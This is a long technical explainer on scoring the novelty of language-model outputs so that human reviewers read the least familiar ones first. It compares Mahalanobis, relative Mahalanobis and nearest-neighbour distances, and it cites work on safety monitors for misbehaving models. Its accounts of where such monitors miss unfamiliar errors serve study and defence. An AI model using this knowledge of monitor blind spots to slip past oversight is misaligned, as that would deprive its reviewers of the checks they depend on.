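# Which representation defines novelty when language-model outputs are scored

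## How a novelty score for a model's output is computed

A novelty score measures how far a text lies from a set of texts that count as familiar. People use these scores to sort a language model's outputs so that a human reader sees the least familiar ones first. Computing a score requires a method for turning each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a formula for the distance between vectors. A text's vector is called its representation, or embedding. Several kinds of model can produce embeddings, and the choice of model can completely change the ranking.

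Answers are ranked because assistants often produce more of them than people can check before users see them, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. Reviewers can check only a fixed number, so they read the highest-ranked answers and the rest reach users unread. Suppose a pharmacist has 5,000 answers about medicines and time to read fifty, and a colleague has already noted the mistakes in several hundred earlier answers. A near-copy of one of those earlier answers would probably teach her little, because any mistake in it is likely to be on the colleague's list. An answer unlike any of them might contain a kind of mistake that nobody has thought to look for.

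Some evidence supports this reasoning. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers, models that label a conversation safe or unsafe, on a deliberately narrow set of examples and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from that set. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar, harmless conversations, a classifier alone flagged 38.8% of the bad conversations on average, and adding a novelty score raised that to 44.8%. The gain is modest, and the detection rate stayed below 10% for three of the seven kinds.

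A novelty score computed from the source text can help find translation errors, but it does not distinguish a good translation of a hard passage from a bad one, because both get the same score. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon, and ranked the passages by the novelty of the Pali source. Passages ranked higher if they had rare words, rare letter sequences, few stock formulas, and few similar passages elsewhere. Reading the top fifth of the translations would catch an estimated 48.7% of the major errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth, but about 76% of the translations read would contain no error. When a panel of stronger models graded the translations directly, adding novelty to their grades made the ranking worse.

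In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) measured the novelty of the outputs themselves. They compared it with human ratings of machine-written summaries using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. For summaries of news, forum posts and chat dialogues combined, lower novelty went with higher ratings (0.385). For summaries of the BBC articles on which the model had trained, there was almost no agreement (0.053). The score therefore helped to identify the kinds of text that the model handled badly, but was little help in finding bad summaries of familiar material.

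Even a perfect estimate of each answer's risk of error would not determine which answers a reviewer should read first. Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers, half of them with planted errors. With a 20% review budget, ranking by risk alone left 0.605 of the wrong answers unread, and ranking by risk combined with ease of repair and impact left 0.600. But after the reviewer had corrected what the available evidence allowed, 0.881 of the wrong answers remained under the risk-only ranking and 0.716 under the combined one. Whether distant outputs are worth reading is therefore a separate question, and it is hard to answer without knowing what affects the distance.

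### From text to score

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes many detectors of unfamiliar text as two functions in sequence, $f(x) = d(g(x))$, where $g$ turns a text into a representation and $d$ turns the representation into a score. This is a good outline, but it leaves several choices unspecified.

Computing a novelty score starts with a reference set, the texts that count as familiar. It may hold training data or outputs that people have already reviewed, and small changes to it can greatly affect the results. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. Their safety classifier flagged none of them, but with the novelty score added, the monitor flagged 98.4%. When the researchers put 20 harmless Swahili conversations into the reference set, that figure fell to 7.6%, while the catch rate for real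 misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%. The translated conversations had the same meaning as the originals, so nearly all of their novelty came from the language.

The vectors come from a language model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called a hidden state. A 200-token answer in a 30-layer model therefore yields 6,000 hidden states.

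Vectors for novelty scoring come from four main sources. A generic sentence encoder is a model trained for general use to map texts of similar meaning to nearby vectors. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further to sort texts under fixed labels, such as safe and unsafe, and its hidden states can serve as the text's vector. A reward model is trained on human preferences between answers to score outputs, and its hidden states can be used the same way. The policy is the language model that generated the outputs, so it has already computed its hidden states before scoring.

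A sentence encoder usually delivers one vector per text. With the others, someone has to pick a layer and then pool, that is, turn the many token vectors of a text into one. The simplest way is to average them, although Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, point out that averaging can discard the very detail that makes a text odd. In symbols, with $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ and $T$ for the number of tokens, the average is

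$$r(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}(x).$$

The novelty score is then

$$N(x) = d\big(r(x), R\big),$$

where $R$ is the set of vectors for the reference texts and $d$ is a distance formula. Some formulas measure from the centre of the reference set and others from its nearest member.

The last step is to choose a threshold $\gamma$ and count a text as new if $N(x) > \gamma$. Hofmann and colleagues describe the usual practice as choosing $\gamma$ so that 95% of held-out familiar texts are classified as familiar. Their own score has the opposite sign, so a high value means familiar, and this difference is a common source of confusion when comparing papers. A pharmacist who can read fifty answers needs no threshold, because she can rank the answers by score and read the top fifty.

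Ren and colleagues scored the novelty of a model's summaries of BBC news articles. Their reference set was 10,000 examples from the model's training data, with the human-written summaries representing familiar outputs. For each new summary, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over its tokens. They then measured the distance from this average to the centre of the reference summaries, after rescaling each direction by the reference set's spread in that direction.

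### AUROC and FPR95

To test a novelty score, researchers mix familiar texts, which come from the same source as the reference set, with texts from a different source, called out-of-distribution (OOD). A good score ranks the OOD texts higher. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD text scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting one half (Saghir, 2026, *Useful Features, Backward Scores*). A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the score tends to rate familiar texts as more novel than OOD texts.

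Ren and colleagues used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as one of the OOD sets for their BBC summariser. The distance reached an AUROC of 0.651 when computed from vectors for the articles and 0.944 when computed from vectors for the summaries the model wrote. The model and the formula were the same in both runs, so embedding the output rather than the prompt can by itself turn a weak detector into a strong one.

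AUROC sums over every possible threshold, while a working system has only one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes performance at a single point. In the convention of Lang and colleagues, familiar texts are the positives. The threshold lets 95% of them through, and FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that slip through with them, so lower is better. (With OOD texts as the positives, FPR95 becomes the share of familiar texts that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. This is generally a different number, whereas AUROC comes out the same either way.)

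A novelty score can do well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95. Hofmann and colleagues also took a summariser trained on BBC news and tested it on Reddit posts. A nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.945 but an FPR95 of 51%, so about half of the Reddit posts would have passed as news. A reviewer who can check only a fixed number of outputs cares about the very top of the list, which neither figure measures directly.

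A high AUROC also doesn't show what the score detected, because any systematic difference between the two sets, including length, can produce one. Saghir adapted a published novelty score to text messages, with spam as the OOD set, and got an AUROC of 0.919. When he compared only spam and ordinary messages of similar length, it fell to 0.530, barely above chance. Matching for length also changes which messages remain in the test, so the drop does not isolate the effect of length.

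### Two outputs in opposite orders

The surface form of a text includes its length, wording, style and formatting. Its content is what it asserts, including facts, quantities and reasoning. Lang and colleagues make a related distinction between semantic shift, where texts belong to a category absent from training, and non-semantic shift, where only the domain or style changes. This distinction suits classification, but it doesn't clearly cover an answer on a familiar topic, in a familiar style, with one wrong number, which is the main concern for someone reviewing medical answers.

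Suppose the answers that the pharmacist's colleague reviewed include one with a known error about a drug interaction. Output A repeats that error in new words. Output B copies a correct reviewed answer almost word for word, but changes a dose of 5 mg to 50 mg. The pharmacist would want to see B first, because only B's error is new.

Now picture a space with two axes, one for differences in wording and one for differences in content. Put the reviewed answer nearest to each output at (0, 0). Relative to it, A lies at (3, 0.2), far away in wording and close in content, and B lies at (0.3, 2). The novelty score is the ordinary straight-line distance after multiplying each coordinate by a weight:

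$$N = \sqrt{(w_{\text{wording}} \cdot x)^2 + (w_{\text{content}} \cdot y)^2}.$$

With a weight of 1 on wording and 0.1 on content, output A scores $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 3.0$ and output B scores $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.36$. Swapping the weights makes B score higher than A.

| Output | Wording × 1, content × 0.1 | Wording × 0.1, content × 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: known error, new words | 3.0 | 0.36 |
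| B: new error, known words | 0.36 | 2.0 |

Both columns use the same formula and the same reviewed answers. If text B should count as new and text A as familiar, AUROC on this tiny test goes from 0 in the first column to 1 in the second.

The coordinates are invented. Real spaces have no labelled axes and typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, any of which may mix wording with content. The weights on wording and content result, without anyone setting them by hand, from how the model was trained, which layer the vectors come from, how pooling combines them and how the distance formula rescales them.

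Output B is a plausible case, though. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, built 1,000 finance questions, each with two candidate answers that differ only in a number. For a question about who owns over 15% of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Averaged over 13 embedding models, the question's vector was closer to the correct answer's vector 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is somewhat indirect evidence about the distance between the answers, since a model could place them far apart without placing the question closer to the correct one. But it suggests that these embedding spaces handle differences like a changed dose badly.

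The reverse problem, unfamiliar material in familiar words, also occurs in practice. Ren and colleagues tested their method on a translation model, and the output distance reached an AUROC of only 0.482 when legal texts were the out-of-distribution set. The researchers suggest this may be because the legal texts shared 48.8% of their single words with the training data, more than any other test set did.

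Whatever the source of the vectors, a distance-based novelty score depends on which differences between texts the distances reflect, and training does not generally require a model to capture all of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Distance in the classifier's feature space detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, because their features overlapped heavily with those of cats. Telling cats from trucks had not required features that separate cats from dogs. Similarly, if a text classifier's labels do not depend on the dose, its training does not require features that separate texts differing only in dose.

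Features can also distinguish two groups of texts even when a distance score computed from them does not. Saghir described tweets by nine features of how a small language model's internal vectors change from layer to layer, using hateful tweets as the out-of-distribution set and matching tweet lengths. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of these features separated hateful tweets from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from the ordinary tweets, computed from the same features, gave an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful tweets tended to score as more familiar than ordinary ones. The centre of the hateful tweets was farther from the reference set, but the tweets clustered so tightly around that centre that many were closer to the reference set than ordinary tweets were.

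## Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances

In the example of outputs A and B, the weights on wording and content were arbitrary. The Mahalanobis distance takes its weights from the reference set, giving large weights to directions in which familiar texts vary little. Other common formulas have no explicit weights but still favour some differences over others, for instance by ignoring vector length or using only the closest few reference texts.

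Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$d_{\cos}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) lie about 12.7 units apart in a straight line, but they point the same way, so their cosine distance is 0. Once every vector has length 1, the squared straight-line distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, and both give the same ranking.

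### Weights from the spread of the reference set

The Mahalanobis distance needs two statistics of the $n$ reference vectors $r_i$. One is their mean $\mu$. The other is their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i-\mu)(r_i-\mu)^\top .$$

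For a new vector $z$, the squared distance is

$$M(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, describe an equivalent procedure, which transforms the space so that the reference vectors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 in every direction, then measures straight-line distance. The formula treats the reference set as one Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around a single centre, and a point at a larger distance lies in a thinner part of the cloud.

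Suppose the reference set has mean (0, 0) and uncorrelated axes, with variance 4 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is $2^2/4 = 1$. The point (0, 0.5) is a quarter as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is five standard deviations away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$.

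This reweighting is what the pharmacist wants if the first axis is style and the second is content. But if the reviewed answers all follow one template and cover hundreds of drugs, style has the smaller variance, so the formula magnifies a change of template and plays down a change of content.

Papers differ on whether to take the square root. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) takes it. *LPDS* (2026), which compares a language model's responses with its responses to correctly solved variants of the same problem, calls the squared quantity the distance. Taking the root doesn't change a ranking by $M$, but it can change the result when the distance is added to another score or subtracted from another distance. For example, Feng and colleagues added a multiple of the distance to their safety classifier's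 output, so squaring the distance would have changed the balance between the two.

When the reference texts carry class labels, each class $k$ can have its own mean $\mu_k$. The classes usually share one covariance matrix, computed from each text's deviation from its own class mean, and the novelty score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$N(z) = \min_k M_k(z), \qquad M_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

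*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, uses the square root of this form with two classes, safe and unsafe, so an unsafe request of a known kind is probably close to one of the two centres and counts as familiar. Feng and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to safe conversations only, so the same request could lie far from its centre. The pharmacist wants repeats of known errors to rank low, so the reference set should include the erroneous answers as well as the correct ones.

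### Subtracting a background

The relative Mahalanobis distance compares two fits. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, defined it, with squared distances, as

$$R_k(z) = M_k(z) - M_0(z),$$

and took the smallest value over the classes as the novelty score. The term $M_0$ is the distance to a background Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. Apart from a constant factor and offset, $R_k$ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: it is high when the vector is much more probable under the background than under the class.

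The original relative Mahalanobis method used the whole training set as its background, ignoring the labels. With only one class, that background would be identical to the reference set and every text would score 0. Text generators have no classes, so the background has to be a separate, broader collection of texts.

Now give the earlier reference set a background with the same mean and covariance diag(4, 1).

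| Point | Ordinary distance | Squared distance to reference set | Squared distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 25 | 0.25 | 24.75 |

The point (6, 0) is three standard deviations out in style, but its relative score is 0 because style has a variance of 4 in both sets and cancels. If the reviewed answers in the reference set shared a house style, with a variance of 0.25, even the point (2, 0) would score $16 - 1 = 15$. If style instead had a variance of 4 in the reference set and 1 in the background, the point (6, 0) would score $9 - 36 = -27$ and count as more familiar than the centre of the reference set.

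The averages have to match too. If the variance is 4 in both sets but the background is centred at 2 on the style axis, the point (6, 0) scores $9 - 4 = 5$, and the score keeps rising as style moves further in that direction. Subtracting a background therefore cancels style only when style has the same average and variance in the reference set and the background. Answers from a single assistant measured against a background of web pages would probably not meet this condition.

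Taking square roots of the distances before subtracting them can reverse a ranking by relative Mahalanobis distance. If one text has squared distances of 100 to the reference set and 81 to the background, and another has 9 and 1, subtracting the squared distances gives scores of 19 and 8, so the first text ranks as more novel. With square roots the scores are 1 and 2, so the second does.

### Why the plain distance missed nearby texts

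Ren, Fort and colleagues distinguished far-OOD inputs, which differ from the reference set in both meaning and style, from near-OOD inputs, which resemble it in meaning. The plain distance worked well on the far kind and often failed on the near kind. To find out why, they split it into one term per direction:

$$M(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d},$$

where the directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, $\lambda_d$ is the reference set's variance along direction $d$, and $l_d$ is how far $z$ lies from the mean along it.

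Each term averages about 1 for a familiar text, whether or not its direction is related to novelty. If the vectors are Gaussian, the sum over $D$ directions has a mean of $D$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. In 768 dimensions, the mean is 768 and the standard deviation is about 39. A text that lies five standard deviations from the mean in one direction and is ordinary in all the others adds only about 24 to the sum, which is less than one standard deviation of the sum.

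The researchers saw this pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with images from CIFAR-10's ten categories as the OOD set. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions of largest variance but resembled familiar images in the remaining directions, which contributed much of the total distance. Subtracting the background distance reduced that contribution to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. In a simulation with a single informative direction, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.831, and the relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

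They also tested two kinds of sequence: short requests to a digital assistant, from CLINC, and bacterial DNA, from a genomics benchmark. The OOD requests express intentions missing from the training labels, and the OOD DNA sequences come from bacteria outside the training classes. For the DNA task, they used a model pretrained on genomic data in the style of BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Test and source of the vectors | Plain distance, AUROC | Relative distance, AUROC |
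|---|---|---|
| CLINC, pretrained BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC, fine-tuned BERT | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Genomics, small network trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Genomics, pretrained BERT | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| Genomics, fine-tuned BERT | 0.559 | 0.720 |

On CLINC, the whole gain disappeared after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that training on the labels had removed most of the features that familiar and OOD requests share, leaving little for the background to cancel. On the genomics task, the relative distance kept its lead, but with the fine-tuned model it only matched a simpler score based on the classifier's confidence, at 0.720.

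The plain distance was also unstable. As the small genomics network trained from step 50,000 to step 500,000, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531.

These figures come from small, older models applied to short requests and DNA, so they are weak evidence of how large the gain would be on a page-long answer from a current model. The arithmetic behind the failure doesn't depend on the model, though, and the number of dimensions has since grown.

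### Too few texts for the covariance

A covariance matrix in $D$ dimensions has $D(D+1)/2$ separate entries. For a language model with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, that is about 8.4 million. The pharmacist's colleague has reviewed only several hundred answers. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse, which the plain Mahalanobis formula requires.

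Maciejewski and colleagues drew reference points and test points from the same Gaussian, so every test point was familiar by construction. In high dimensions, the test points still lay farther from the fitted centre than the reference points did. With 5,000 reference points in 2,000 dimensions, the researchers concluded that out-of-distribution points are recognisable only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 reference points, the limit fell to about 50. (If the covariance were known exactly, familiar points would lie about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from the centre.) A threshold set from the reference texts would therefore flag too many familiar texts as novel, so it should be set from familiar texts that were not used in the fit.

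They then compared the shared-covariance Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. With two classes of 1,000 points each in 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis AUROC was about 0.5, while the local outlier factor stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, their AUROCs were close. The smaller setting is especially unfavourable to the Mahalanobis distance because 2,000 points cannot span all 2,000 dimensions once the two class means are subtracted, and a reviewer with only a few hundred texts is in a worse position still.

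One remedy is the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations and divides each coordinate's squared deviation from the mean by its variance. This requires only $D$ variance estimates, but it doesn't detect unusual combinations of values that are each common. Suppose length and number of bullet points both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so long answers nearly always have many bullets. With the full covariance matrix, an answer one standard deviation above average in length and one below in bullets has a squared distance of 20, while an answer one standard deviation above average in both has a squared distance of about 1. The diagonal version gives 2 for both.

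Maciejewski and colleagues tried separate, shared and diagonal covariances on image classifiers and found that none was consistently best. On some benchmarks, Euclidean distance did better than the full Mahalanobis distance.

### Directions with almost no variance

Another remedy is to drop the low-variance directions. Bolluyt and Comaniciu observe that a particular dataset may use only a small part of a large pretrained model's space. The variance in the unused directions is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies noise. Their reduced-rank Mahalanobis distance, ReMaD, keeps only enough of the highest-variance directions to account for 95% or 99% of the total variance. A fixed rule chooses between the two percentages based on how quickly the variances fall off, so the method needs no tuning on OOD examples.

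Across three image models and four image datasets, ReMaD's average performance beat both straight-line and ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 cases, though many gains were small. For OpenAI's CLIP model with ImageNet photographs as the reference set, AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.658 on similar OOD images and from 0.774 to 0.825 on dissimilar ones. ReMaD adds a low-compute fix for a known numerical problem, but the tests did not include text.

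This repair can remove evidence along with noise. In the reference set with covariance diag(4, 0.01), the first axis holds 99.8% of the variance, so ReMaD would keep that axis and discard the other. The squared distance of (0, 0.5) would drop from 25 to 0. If a changed dose shows up only in a direction where correct answers hardly vary, ReMaD would not detect it.

A standard detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) instead scores a text by the part of its vector that ReMaD discards, which lies outside the high-variance directions. In *Text-ADBench*, a benchmark of unusual-text detection (Xiao and Fan, 2025), this detector's AUROC averaged 0.717 over 33 kinds of embedding and 12 datasets, compared with 0.777 for a nearest-neighbour distance.

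Evidence is mixed on whether novelty shows up in high-variance or low-variance directions. Ren, Fort and colleagues found it in the high-variance directions of their image classifier. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, studied a range of image models, one of which detected OOD images best using only the lower-variance half of its directions. For language models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) places the clearest signs of inputs that trigger misbehaviour in low-variance directions. Its detector applies a diagonal Mahalanobis distance to the change in the last token's hidden state from one layer to the next, because this distance gives low-variance directions more weight. A low-variance direction can carry signal or noise, and the reference set alone isn't enough to tell which.

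### One Gaussian for several clusters

The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that familiar texts surround a single centre. For example, suppose a one-dimensional reference set has two equal clusters at −10 and 10, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 101. A text at 0 is far from every reference text, but its squared distance is 0, the lowest possible score. A typical familiar text at 10 scores about 0.99. With a separate mean for each cluster, the text at 0 scores 100 and the text at 10 scores 0, which is the correct order.

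In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) objected to using the distance with text generators. Classifiers come with labels, so each class can have its own centre, but translations and chat replies have no obvious classes. The researchers projected the hidden states of translation models onto two dimensions and saw several clusters where the method assumes one.

The damage in their own tests depended on how the input was unusual. They scored the inputs to translation and dialogue models with the Mahalanobis distance and with a detector that finds the most similar pattern of next-word probabilities in a reference set. The Mahalanobis distance did better when the input was in the wrong language, such as Catalan given to a Spanish translator (AUROC 0.92 against 0.88). It did slightly worse on unexpected kinds of dialogue (0.84 against 0.86) and clearly worse when the subject area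 changed, for example to medical text (0.78 against 0.86). Even that larger gap can't be attributed to the clusters alone, because the other detector uses probabilities instead of hidden states.

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) argues that different types of security flaw, software projects and patches occupy separate regions of the embedding space for source code. It therefore uses nearest-neighbour cosine distance as its main score and a diagonal Mahalanobis distance as a baseline.

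With a single Gaussian, adding a few texts of a new kind to the reference set can also lower the novelty scores of texts unlike any in the set. Suppose 1,000 reference texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 along some axis, and a new kind of text appears at 5. Its squared distance is 2,500. Adding 20 such texts to the reference set raises the variance to about 0.49, and the squared distance falls to 49. This probably explains why 20 Swahili conversations were enough to remove most of the false alarms in Feng and colleagues' monitor. But the larger variance also reduces the squared distance of a text at −5, where there are no reference texts, from 2,500 to about 53. Its nearest-neighbour distance would not change. With the Mahalanobis distance, a reviewer who adds each batch of checked answers to the reference set could therefore hide errors that nobody has seen.

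### Vector length

Cosine distance discards the length of a vector and Mahalanobis distance keeps it. Janiak and colleagues explored the options in between by replacing each vector $z$ with

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}}$$

before computing a Mahalanobis distance. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta = 1$ every vector has length 1. Values between 0 and 1 shrink the differences in length, and negative values exaggerate them. One argument for normalising is that the lengths often vary too much for a Gaussian to fit well.

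They averaged FPR95 over 15 image models and several OOD datasets; lower is better.

| Scaling | Plain distance, FPR95 | Relative distance, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\beta = 0$) | 0.415 | 0.375 |
| Unit length ($\beta = 1$) | 0.392 | 0.368 |
| $\beta$ predicted from other datasets | 0.375 | 0.361 |
| Best $\beta$ in hindsight | 0.358 | 0.353 |

Scaling vectors to unit length helped on average but not for every model. It cut the FPR95 of the plain distance from 0.436 to 0.298 for one version of BEiTV2, but raised it from 0.532 to 0.577 for a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection. The best $\beta$ also varied between OOD datasets, so no single scaling is a safe default. Subtracting a background helped most with models that had not been fine-tuned on the reference categories, as Ren, Fort and colleagues had found on CLINC.

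All of this evidence comes from images. Each language model needs a separate test of how much the length of a text's vector reflects the text's novelty and how much it reflects style or word count.

### Nearest neighbours and crowded regions

A nearest-neighbour score needs neither a mean nor a covariance. It is the distance from the new text to the $k$-th closest text in the reference set:

$$N_k(z) = \|z - r_{(k)}\|,$$

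where $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference vector. A widely used version, which *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets out step by step, first scales all vectors to unit length. It then computes the same distance for every reference text and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, say 5%, lies above it. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses cosine distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which gives the same ranking. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), on questions that fall outside a system's knowledge base, also allows the average distance to the nearest examples.

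The choice of $k$ determines how many similar texts it takes to make something familiar. If the colleague has noted a particular error once, a repeat of it is close to one reviewed answer and may be far from all the others. The repeat counts as familiar with $k = 1$ but may still look new with $k = 3$, the value Xiao and Fan used. A larger $k$ prevents a single stray text in the reference set from making its whole neighbourhood familiar.

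The score also depends on how densely the reference texts cover each region. Suppose the reviewed answers include 300 about paracetamol, typically 0.1 apart, and five about a rare drug, typically 2 apart. A new paracetamol answer lies 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, ten times the usual spacing there. A new answer about the rare drug lies 2 units from its nearest neighbour, which is usual for that region. The nearest-neighbour distance ranks the rare-drug answer as more novel, whereas the local outlier factor, which accounts for local spacing, would rank the paracetamol answer as more novel.

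Either order can be justified, because the rare drug has had little review, which is a reason to read more answers about it, while the paracetamol answer is more unusual for its subject. However, a list ranked by raw distance can fill up with answers on thinly covered subjects. Distances to the nearest neighbours also shrink as the reference set grows, so a threshold chosen for several hundred texts will be too high for several thousand.

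Xiao and Fan provide the broadest recent comparison on language-model embeddings, testing ten detectors on each of 33 embeddings. The embeddings came from older models such as BERT, three open language models adapted to produce embeddings, and OpenAI's embedding service. No detector won on every dataset. With the best embedding for each dataset, the nearest-neighbour distance had the highest average AUROC, 0.907. Averaged over all embeddings, its AUROC was 0.777, third behind a small neural network at 0.789 and the local outlier factor at 0.783. Xiao and Fan did not include a Mahalanobis detector, but Hofmann and colleagues tested both kinds of distance on generated summaries.

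In this benchmark, the choice of embedding mattered more than the choice of formula. With the best embedding for each dataset, the ten detectors averaged between 0.805 and 0.907. The nearest-neighbour distance alone ranged from 0.676 with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, to 0.907 with the best embedding for each dataset. Picking the best embedding in hindsight inflates the upper figure, but the contrast is also large on single datasets. With ordinary text messages as the reference set and spam as the OOD set, the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.334 on BERT's embeddings, so spam usually scored as more familiar than ordinary messages. On the best of the 33 embeddings, the same formula reached 0.946.

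## Generic sentence encoders and what their training keeps

To get vectors, people usually try a generic sentence encoder first, because it needs only the text. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text without hidden states, so an outside reviewer has nothing else to embed. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used the same sentence encoder to score word lists from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models.

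The encoder also stays fixed while the policy changes. Further training alters a policy's hidden states, so reference vectors from last month's version no longer match this month's outputs, and someone has to run every reference text through the new model. A separate encoder avoids this work. It is typically cheap as well. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, point out that encoders tend to have millions of parameters where text generators have billions, and that they process a text in a single pass. (Some recent encoders, such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B, are as large as a small text generator.)

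The drawback is that the encoder was not trained for the reviewer's purpose. The text pairs in its training data largely determine which differences between texts it represents as distance.

### Training on matching pairs

Most encoders start as a pretrained language model, such as BERT. Many are then trained contrastively on large amounts of loosely paired text and afterwards fine-tuned on labelled data, according to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026).

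Contrastive training uses pairs of texts that should match, such as a question and its answer, or a title and its article. For each text $x$, the partner $x^+$ is the positive. The negatives $x^-_j$ are texts that should not match, usually taken from the other pairs in the same batch. The encoder turns all of them into vectors, and the training program computes the cosine similarity $s$ between $x$ and each candidate, which is one minus the cosine distance. The loss for $x$ is then

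$$L(x) = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(x,x^-_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive constant. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of all the candidates. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to raise this probability, which moves matching texts together and pushes the others apart.

Suppose $x$ is a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. Its positive is a correct answer, and its two negatives are answers about storing insulin and treating hay fever. With similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of the positive is 0.991 and the loss is 0.009. The encoder can reach this loss by matching topic alone, and it then has almost nothing left to learn from the example.

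Adding a third negative, a copy of the correct answer with 5 mg changed to 50 mg, at a similarity of 0.79, lowers the probability to 0.52 and raises the loss to 0.65. Training then strongly pushes the encoder to separate the two doses. A batch of unrelated pairs would rarely contain such a negative.

### Why style stays in the vector

Any feature that helps the encoder pick out the right partner lowers the loss, whether it reflects meaning or style. For example, if a question and its answer both come from a chatty forum, and most of the negatives come from journals and news sites, the encoder can use the informal tone to match them.

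Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, analyse a simplified version of the loss that makes this easier to see:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2 - \lambda H,$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector for $x$, $H$ is the entropy of the vectors, which is higher when they are more spread out, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The first term pulls matching texts together and the second spreads all texts apart. The researchers assume that matching texts differ equally in every direction. Under that assumption, an ideal encoder gives all small differences between texts the same weight.

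Without the assumption, the weights depend on the training pairs. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the differences between matching texts. For two nearby texts that differ by $v$, the same minimisation gives

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\, v^\top C^{-1} v.$$

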